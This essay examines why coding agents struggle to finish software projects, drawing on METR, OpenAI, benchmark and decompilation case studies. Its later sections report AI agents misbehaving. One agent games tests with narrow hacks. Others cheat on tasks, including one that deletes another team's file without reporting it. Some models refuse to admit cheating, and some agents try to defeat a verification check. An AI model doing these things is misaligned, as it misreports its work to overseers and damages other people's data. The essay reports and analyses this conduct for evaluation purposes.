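Osmani, who quotes similar complaints from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reports that agents tend not to ask about such things. They misunderstand something early, build a whole feature on it, and the team notices several pull requests later. Suppose the agent assumes that each phone number belongs to one patient. It lets patients confirm an appointment by replying "1" and builds the receptionist's screen around those replies. Then the mother of three replies "1", and nobody knows which child is coming. To fix a mistake that began as a single line, the developer has to change the stored data, the replies and the screen.

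A longer specification would prevent only some of these mistakes, because people discover part of what they want only by using the draft. In *AI Can't Do the Last 20%*, freelance developer Vincent Schmalbach describes design details in his own projects that felt wrong only after he had used a program for a while. He adds that AI can't predict which compromise a client will accept or which small annoyance will bother users every day. Schmalbach sells a coding agent, so he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of such tools, but his account covers only his own work and gives no measurements.

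### Fitting into existing code

New code has to fit the program around it, but a coding agent can satisfy a request with code that doesn't. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes how a researcher built a code analysis tool, mostly with Claude Code and Opus 4.5. The agent tended to find the smallest change that passed the current tests. To tell variables from theorems, for example, it added a rule that any name shorter than three characters must be a variable. When the researcher gave it one example of a task, it often wrote code that worked only for that example. It also wrote new functions that duplicated existing ones. Once the researcher explained a better design, the agent implemented it efficiently.

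People also make changes that ignore a program's structure. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group of programmers extending a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, that another group had written. The new group had the full code, extensive documentation and the original programmers' advice, but it repeatedly proposed patches that ignored the compiler's structure and would have destroyed its simplicity. The original group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the structure useless.

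Patches of this kind make later work slower and riskier. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the IBM failures to earlier attempts to fix other failures. Decades before AI wrote any of the code, professionals went through the same cycle that Osmani saw among beginners. This cycle helps explain why the end of a project can drag on. People make most of their corrections then, and each correction can introduce a new fault.

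### Security, speed and accessibility

A draft can do everything requested and still be insecure, slow or impossible for some people to use. Osmani noticed that AI-built demonstrations often ignored accessibility, ran badly on slower devices and showed error messages that made no sense to ordinary users. A demonstration rarely reveals these faults, because the person giving it usually has a fast computer and good eyesight, and isn't testing the software's security.

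The reminder feature could have all three kinds of fault:

- The page where patients confirm a visit has the appointment number in its web address, so anyone who changes 4817 to 4818 sees another patient's name and treatment.
- The program sends texts one at a time and takes half a second over each. A test with 40 patients finishes in 20 seconds, but 100,000 patients would take almost 14 hours, and many would get their reminder in the middle of the night.
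- The switch that turns reminders on is a colored picture without a label, so a blind receptionist's screen reader announces only "button".

Each repair may be small, but checking every page and every new feature for the same faults is slow, and a later change can bring them back. Osmani suspects that AI can't supply this kind of polish because it comes from empathy and care. That seems too pessimistic about faults that software can detect. An agent can run a tool that flags unlabeled buttons, or simulate 100,000 messages, if someone thinks to ask. A label that exists but confuses people is harder for it to detect.

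### Checking the result

As a program improves, it becomes harder to show that it is good enough. Suppose the company wants to be 95 percent sure that reminders go wrong less than once in 100 messages. If it tests realistic messages drawn at random, it needs about 300 correct results in a row. To be equally sure that they go wrong less than once in 1,000 messages, it needs about 3,000. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate takes about ten times as many tests to confirm.

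That is manageable when a computer can check whether each message is correct, which is unusually easy in some projects. For the reminders, a person may have to decide what a correct message would be. Cobb and Mills recommended choosing tests in proportion to how people use the software, so that the most common failures show up first. They calculated that this increased the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the code. However, they were promoting their own development method, and they gave harmless and serious failures equal weight in the calculation.

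Agents write and run their own tests, but the tests repeat the misunderstandings in their code. An agent that mistakenly treats the office as open on Sundays will write a test for a Sunday reminder, and the test will pass. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measured this problem. Ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. Among the stages where the agent's own last test passed, only 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests.

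Someone else has to check AI-assisted code, and developers don't always do it. Osmani cites a survey in which 48 percent of developers said they consistently checked such code before committing it, and 38 percent said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing code written by people.

### Understanding the code and answering for it

Naur used the compiler story to argue that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the code, which he called a theory, rather than the code itself. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. The dental company's code contains only the number 20, but the developer knows that reminders stop at eight in the evening because one practice complained, and that she can therefore move the limit to nine for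 the others.

Naur thought that documentation could never fully capture programmers' understanding of a program, and that new programmers had to get it by working alongside people who already had it. When the last of those people leave, the program "dies", meaning that it still runs but nobody can change it intelligently.

When an agent writes a program, its developers can barely understand it on the day they finish it. Osmani uses another writer's term, "comprehension debt", for the growing gap between the code a team has and the code it understands. He describes merging a feature written by Claude once he had skimmed the code and the tests had passed. Three days later he couldn't explain how it worked. A developer who writes the draft by hand builds this understanding along the way, but one who uses an agent has to build it afterward, and that time looks like part of finishing.

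Naur based his claim that nobody can revive a dead program from its documentation alone on two cases he knew of, which don't support a claim that strong. An agent can read a large program in minutes and answer questions about it, so a new developer no longer has to work everything out alone. But the agent can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as the complaint about late texts. Naur advised teams to throw away a dead program and write a new one, which takes much less work with agents. However, the new version would probably lose some of the odd lines that handled rare cases, and the team would have to rediscover those cases.

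Someone also has to answer for the result. If 300 patients get a text at three in the morning, the practices will call the company to ask what happened and whether it will happen again. An agent may find the cause within minutes, but a person still has to decide what to promise the practices, and she will be reluctant to promise anything about code she doesn't understand. She therefore has a reason to spend time understanding a draft even when it turns out to contain no errors.

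### Twenty steps that must all succeed

An ending can also go badly because of a mistake much earlier. If a feature takes twenty steps and a failure at any one of them ruins it, the chances of success multiply, like the qualities in Kremer's O-ring model:

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right therefore fails at almost two thirds of such features. The formula also means that small improvements matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a given level s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

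number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that does so 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to time, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then reach 99 percent only on tasks of less than a minute. This would explain why an agent can produce an impressive draft of a large feature but be too unreliable to finish it alone.

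### When the steps are not independent

These calculations assume that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next, but it often does. In the *FeatureArc* experiment, agents passed the tests for a stage's new behavior 70.2 percent of the time after a successful stage and 22.6 percent of the time after a failed one. Part of the difference may come from some features being harder throughout. But Wang and colleagues found a defect from an earlier stage in 72.9 percent of the later stages that failed.

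When errors cluster like this, the twenty-step calculation is too pessimistic for a given average reliability. At 95 percent reliability per step, an agent makes an average of one error per feature. If the errors are independent, 36 percent of features have none, but if they come five at a time, 80 percent have none. The developer then has fewer bad drafts to fix, but each has several connected errors.

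A step can also become less reliable because of what surrounds it. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple running sum and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones most models made, although models that reasoned before answering were not affected. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) tested two open reasoning models on tasks of different lengths and found that doubling the number of steps made them do worse even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to work with.

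Zhao showed that agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether the end of a task is riskier or safer than the beginning. This applies to Ord's February 2026 *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which withdrew his assumption of a constant risk. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk per minute falls as a task continues, which would make the end the safer part.

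Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure in every minute and the other half a 10 percent risk. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is only 1.5 percent, although no task has become safer. The risk could rise toward the end of every task and still produce the same overall curve. Ord also pointed out that two formulas that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can do with 99 percent reliability, so his earlier figure of under a minute is very uncertain.

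### Errors that an agent notices

The twenty-step calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it makes an error at 5 percent of steps but finds and fixes some of those errors, only the rest count against it:

| Share of errors fixed | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 17% | 43% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 85% | 86% |

Agents have handled some kinds of errors much better than others. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three agents turned visual designs into working web pages, and researchers found 590 errors in the records. The agents corrected about 70 percent of them. They fixed more than 85 percent when a tool reported a specific fault, such as a syntax error, but only 17 percent when they got an ambiguous signal about the configuration. In *FeatureArc*, the agents received no signal about an earlier failure, and they noticed it in only about 5 percent of the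 stages that followed one.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how errors developed in 1,794 runs by agents using models from 2025. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In the failed runs, the decisive error typically came at about the seventh step, and by about the twelfth the agent could no longer recover. The first visible sign of trouble appeared at about the sixteenth step, when it was usually too late to save the run. A person who takes over at the end then has to trace the fault back to an early decision.

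Asking an agent to check its own work may not be enough. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a widely cited finding that language models don't reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Osmani has had better results by giving the code to the same model in a new session, without the history that led to the mistake.

With a good enough check at every step, even very long chains can succeed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. They asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing answer, the right answer wins with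 probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If a single attempt at each step is right 95 percent of the time, twenty steps all succeed 36 percent of the time. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by three votes raises the accuracy of each step to 99.985 percent and the chance that all twenty succeed to 99.7 percent.

The method works only when the steps are small and well defined and the right answer is the most likely one. Most of the dental feature does not meet these conditions. If nine of ten agents assume that each phone number belongs to one patient, the wrong answer will win the vote. Voting and automatic tests remove the errors that are easiest to recognize, so a disproportionate share of the errors left at the end of a project are wrong assumptions and misjudged requirements.

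### Harder, or only a larger share of the work

People who complain about finishing a project often mix two claims. One is that finishing is the larger or harder part, with or without AI. The other is that finishing takes as long as it always did and only looks larger because AI has shortened the rest.

The share of time a developer spends on finishing doesn't show how much AI has helped with it. Suppose she now spends 70 percent of her time on finishing. Perhaps a feature used to take her 100 hours, 30 of them finishing, and AI cut the other 70 hours to 13. Finishing would then be about 70 percent of the new 43-hour total, even though AI saved her no time on it. Or perhaps finishing always took 70 of the 100 hours, and AI halved it along with the rest of the work, leaving 35 hours of finishing out of 50. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the hours from before AI as well as today's.

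Osmani's second essay supports the claim that only the share has changed. He writes that the most successful developers spend 70 percent of their time defining the problem and planning how to verify the result, and 30 percent on execution. He adds that this reverses the traditional proportions and that total time has fallen dramatically. This would happen if execution shrank from 70 hours to 13 and the other 30 hours of work stayed the same. Schmalbach's account supports the claim that finishing was always harder. Even before AI, he made quick progress on the main features and then took longer over strange inputs, awkward integrations and background jobs that sometimes failed. He writes that AI gets him to those problems sooner. Both claims may be true of the same project, but neither writer recorded his hours.

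AI may also have added new finishing work, such as removing unwanted changes and learning how unfamiliar code works. In that case, finishing would take more hours as well as a larger share of the project. A company could test this by building similar features with and without an agent and recording the hours spent before and after the first mostly working draft. If finishing took 30 hours without the agent and 45 with it, the faster first draft would have led to 15 extra hours of work later.

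None of this would show whether finishing is harder for AI in particular. Researchers could test that by having agents write first drafts of some programs and fix the remaining problems in other, nearly finished ones, choosing tasks of both kinds that take a skilled person equally long. If agents did clearly worse at the fixing, the last stretch would be harder for them for reasons other than its length.

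*FeatureArc* gives weak evidence that the end of a project may not be harder in itself. Agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages and, when the previous stage had succeeded, did at least as well on the next stage's new behavior. The comparison favors the later stages, because the features that got through the previous stage were probably easier, and because a first stage also had to leave the program's existing behavior intact. A fairer test would start every agent on the later stages from the same correct code. If agents then did as well on the last stage as on the first, their trouble at the end of a project would come mainly from their own earlier mistakes.

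## What coding agents complete without human help

How often a coding agent finishes a job alone depends on how the finished work is judged. Researchers usually use automatic tests, which cost almost nothing to run. For a program that texts appointment reminders, a test might check that a patient with a Tuesday appointment gets a message on Monday. It can't check whether a colleague would understand the code, or whether the agent rewrote something the program already had. A maintainer considers these questions before merging a pull request, and may reject code that passes every test.

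### Working code that nobody would merge

In August 2025, METR published a small study that compared the two standards. Its researchers took 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in their early-2025 trial with developers. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The researchers then ran those tests on the agent's code.

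It passed them 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then read one patch (a proposed set of changes) for each of 15 issues and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how many of the patches had each kind of fault:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
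| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these five faults. Apart from the main function, the patches that passed the tests were hardly better than those that failed, though four patches are too few to say much.

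One issue was a request for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version did the same job as the maintainer's. But the agent wrote new code to count the characters, although the project already had a function for that, and added unnecessary checks. Its work also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

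That was the shortest repair among the patches that passed the tests. Estimated repair times averaged 26 minutes for the passing patches and 42 minutes for all 15. These are rough guesses by people who had not worked on the projects, but they suggest that a passing patch still left about a third of the original work to do. If so, AI should have saved the maintainers time, yet developers on such projects took longer with AI in METR's trial. The repair estimates may leave out much of the time those developers spent directing and checking the AI.

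The study tested one model in a plain setup on mature projects with unusually high standards. The agent also got only one attempt. If a maintainer had asked for missing documentation, the agent might have added it within a minute.

### What newer models changed

In March, METR (2026) made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that scores an agent's code by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

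The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68 percent of them, so acceptance is evidently an inconsistent standard. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the figures imply that maintainers would have merged a little under 40 percent of the agents' passing patches.

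The adjustment assumes that reviewers judge AI code as inconsistently as they judge human code. If some of them recognized the human patches, which were already part of their projects, the 68 percent figure is too high and the study overstates the gap.

The faults in the patches changed as the models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues in the sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more mergeable patches, but also more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced few additional mergeable patches, but many of its patches had nothing worse than poor code quality on issues where the earlier model would have failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

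Agents were therefore moving from code that didn't work to code that worked but needed tidying. An agent can often do the tidying itself once someone tells it what is wrong, and METR does not regard the gap between test scores and acceptance as a fundamental limit. METR's evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores is weak. It estimated a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year, but this fell to about 4 among models that were the best available when released, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores.

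The earlier study found no mergeable patches, while the later one, a few months afterward, found about half of the passing patches mergeable. That difference doesn't measure agents' progress, because the tasks and review standards also differed. The human solutions in the earlier study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. The later reviewers also agreed to ignore missing tests, a fault in nearly every patch of the earlier study. According to the link site Backlist, a newer benchmark called FrontierCode scores agents on whether maintainers would merge their code, which would make it easier to compare acceptance across models.

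### How a time horizon is estimated

Neither study shows how large a job an agent can handle. Researchers often measure this with the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

The estimate takes three steps. People with the right skills attempt a large set of tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. The AI system then attempts the same tasks. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

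p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* collects the results. In February 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50 percent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 63 minutes. Three years earlier, GPT-4's horizons had been about four minutes and 37 seconds. The two figures for Opus 4.6 give a k of about 0.53, and the rest of its curve follows:

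| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 90% |
| 63 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The 80 percent horizon is so much shorter because the curve is so flat. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, as the calculation with twenty steps showed, but that explains only part of the difference. If the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of every task, its 80 percent horizon would be about 4 hours and 40 minutes, a third of its 50 percent horizon. It is actually a fourteenth. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ widely in difficulty for the agent. It fails at some one-hour tasks and completes some that take a week, so a task's length is only a rough guide to whether the agent will complete it.

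The relevant horizon depends on the consequences of a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to the dental company's developer if she can see at a glance that a chart is wrong, but even 80 percent is low if she wants to hand over a change to the scheduling code and leave the agent unsupervised.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and says it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. The figure is presumably the 50 percent horizon. If success rates still fall with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon would be about three hours.

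These numbers come from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. When an agent completes nearly all of the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent.

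Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR would have to pay for 90 weeks of skilled work to have three people each attempt 30 week-long tasks. The lengths of the new tasks are therefore estimates, and the time horizon can be no more accurate than those estimates.

Even measured task lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons in late November after allowing for such errors. If the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. A horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

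The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but does not change their growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks look too short and the estimated growth wrong too.

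The hours also depend on who does the tasks. METR usually gives them to skilled contractors who don't know the project, and it expects them to take longer than people who do. A task that takes a newcomer a week may take the developer who wrote the scheduling code a couple of days.

The other difficulty is that some work has no automatic test. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A person has to judge such work, which is slow, and expert judges are inconsistent, as the 47 human patches showed.

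### What happened to the tasks OpenAI handed over

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark. OpenAI has instead counted how its agents did on the work that its research staff actually gave them. It described the method in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and published newer figures in a November report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how many tasks agents completed without human intervention:

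| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79 percent for watching a new model's training for signs of trouble, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A likely reason is that a monitoring agent changes little and soon finds out whether an alarm was justified. Serving code has to be fast, correct for every request and compatible with a large existing system, so it involves many of the difficulties that slow the end of any project. But the two kinds of task may also differ in length, and the figures don't show which difference matters most.

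Some of the tasks that agents did not complete alone still succeeded with human help. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that still held in October, the 35 percent of tasks that succeeded unaided would be less than half of all successes, so more than 70 percent of tasks would have succeeded. The share of successes involving intervention has probably fallen since, but agents presumably still complete many tasks with some help.

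The number of times a researcher intervenes doesn't measure how much they helped the agent. Telling it to carry on adds almost nothing, but mentioning that siblings can share a phone number takes no longer and may keep an entire reminder feature from failing.

### How far to trust these percentages

An AI system investigated what happened in each of OpenAI's tasks, judged whether the task had succeeded, and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the system could determine. The November figures probably come from a similar procedure.

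Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change a success rate a lot. Suppose the outcome is unclear for 30 of 100 tasks and the agent succeeded in 46 percent of the other 70, or 32 tasks. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 32 percent, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 62 percent, if they all succeeded. The unclear tasks are also not a random sample, because some work is harder to check. A crash is obvious, but it may take months to learn whether an agent's analysis pointed the research in a good direction. The percentages are therefore most reliable for work that is easy to check, which is also the work that agents do best.

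The mix of tasks also changed. In January, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. A shift like this can raise the overall success rate even if agents don't get better at any type of task. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the work and serving makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30 to 47 percent.

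That is an extreme example, and staff were also handing over harder tasks, which would have lowered the average. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the problem, but people may have learned which tasks within each length band suit an agent and how to describe them. This benefits OpenAI, but the agents account for only part of it, and it may take time to appear at a company whose staff know less about AI.

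Changes in how OpenAI researchers get technical help provide evidence that does not depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in the main channel for technical questions also declined. Researchers could have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers had not been good enough, so agents probably now do much of this troubleshooting.

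### Why an agent's own report is not enough

The *FeatureArc* experiment showed that agents are often wrong about their own work, so their reports can't be relied on to count finished tasks. Agents also sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut that meets the apparent goal but defeats its purpose. In a few runs of its August 2025 study, METR discovered that the agent had found the maintainer's finished solution online, and it excluded those runs.

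For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security company Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, and its new Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

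In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Because the space was free, the task would have passed a check of its stated goal. Asking the agent afterward may not reveal the problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

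Gray Swan's percentages show that a report of success is much less reliable from some models than from others. If an agent cheats in most runs, its reports are close to worthless. If it cheats in 0.8 percent of them, a company that assigns it 1,000 tasks a week would still get about eight such results, and couldn't identify them from the reports alone. The percentages don't show how often an agent will cheat at a particular company, because Gray Swan's scenarios presumably contain opportunities to cheat that many real tasks lack. For the best models, honest mistakes are probably the bigger problem. In either case, someone has to check the result against something the agent did not produce, such as hidden tests, a reviewer's opinion or the other team's missing file.

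### How fast the unfinished part is shrinking

OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not complete alone fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks fell from 87 to 65 percent. If both shares kept shrinking at the same proportional rates, the first would halve in about 14 months and the second in about 17.

That rate is compatible with a time horizon that grows tenfold in a year. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, an agent that completes half of all tasks of some length would complete 77 percent of them after its horizon had grown tenfold, so its failures would fall from 50 to 23 percent. By the same reasoning, the 80 percent horizon would take about 14 months to reach the current length of the 50 percent horizon. A company that waits for reliable agents will therefore be more than a year behind the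 50 percent horizon, though perhaps not much more.

These rates apply best to work that a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way. Developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is simplest when a program can check them. Tests can show whether a function works, and formatting tools can detect untidy code, so those parts of the remaining work should keep shrinking quickly. Documentation and readability are harder to score, but models released up to September 2025 were already getting better at both.

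Progress takes longest to show, and may also be slowest, on tasks where people disagree about what a good result is or learn only much later whether they got one. METR's staff could not use any of the tests that models designed for them, and at OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August.

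## Projects that agents have finished almost entirely

Agents have also nearly finished some very large projects. In 2026 they rebuilt the source code of commercial video games and turned two famous mathematical proofs into code that a computer can check step by step. People had expected such jobs to take years. In each case a program could check whether a piece of the work was right, which is rarely possible for work like the dental company's text reminders.

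### Rebuilding old games

Decompilation reverses a compiler's work by recovering source code from a game's machine code. In the strictest form, "matching" decompilation, hobbyists write C code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published game. They can then modify the game, study its glitches or move it to other machines.

Decompiling by hand is slow. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes small volunteer teams spending hours on a single function. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) cites Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of the tracking site decomp.dev, who wrote that even a moderately sized game took several active contributors years. One volunteer who programs for a living told the site Read Only Memo that he still faced a steep learning curve and relied on the community for answers.

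*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes how an agent decompiles a Nintendo 64 game. The agent takes one function, writes C code for it, compiles the code and compares the result with the original. If the bytes match, the agent adds the function to the project, checks that everything still builds and commits the change. If it makes no progress after about ten attempts, it records the function as difficult and stops.

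The programmer Simon Willison reports that the share of the game's code that had been matched rose from 20 to 25 percent between September 3 and November 17, 2025, and then to 45 percent by December 2. Progress became about twenty times faster when the hobbyist stopped working alongside the agent and let a script feed it functions. The script chose the simplest functions first, so this pace could not last.

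The comparison settles whether the code is correct, because two programs with identical bytes behave identically. They share even the original's bugs and its behavior in rare situations that nobody has thought to test, so the long tail is no longer a problem. The comparison doesn't show whether the code is readable. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* adds that a good match should also look like code a programmer of that era would plausibly have written, and a person still has to judge that.

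TechSpot points out that many of the recent successes build on five or six years of volunteer work. AI mostly finished the last stretch, where such projects used to stall. This reverses the usual pattern, in which AI writes a quick draft and people struggle to complete it.

### A playable game with the wrong code

Maurice Heumann's project shows how much the results depend on the way agents' work is checked. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes how he and a few others used agents to rebuild a popular shooter. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80 percent of the game. The rebuilt game launched, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

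Much of it was wrong. The agents had invented logic in some places and removed logic in others. They had also replaced simple settings with a lookup system that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let this through because nobody had defined what "correct" meant and it accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments.

Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026) identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check. By October, after three months, 99 percent of the functions were in place and 83 percent matched byte for byte. The other 16 percent may work just as well, since different bytes can do the same thing, but this comparison can't confirm it. Heumann says the game is fully playable.

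The people on this project wrote little of the code but did a lot of managing. They chose the goal, and later postponed modernizing the game so that "correct" could mean "the same as the original". They kept refining an instruction document, and a script prompted the agents to reread it every hour because the agents tended to lose focus. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them, presumably at pay-per-use prices.

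### Why decomp.dev closed

On October 15, 2026, Encounter announced the end of decomp.dev. The site switched off its public index but kept its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026). Encounter accepted that AI can speed up decompilation considerably if people guide it and review the code, but complained, Koebler reports, that it had broken the community. People copied unfinished volunteer projects, had AI complete the copies, and contributed nothing back. The administrator could no longer tell which projects people were leading, and the progress bars, once a way to motivate volunteers, had become a contest to use the most tokens.

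Encounter also complained about "half-baked, barely-functional" ports (versions of a game for a different machine). A port can't be checked by matching it to the original byte for byte, because the new machine needs different code. So the agents that could finish a matching decompilation were also helping people release poor ports.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community project to formalize this one in 2024. Anthropic announced on September 4, in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), that its model Claude had formalized it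 in 11 days. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who had only set out to see whether Claude could make progress.

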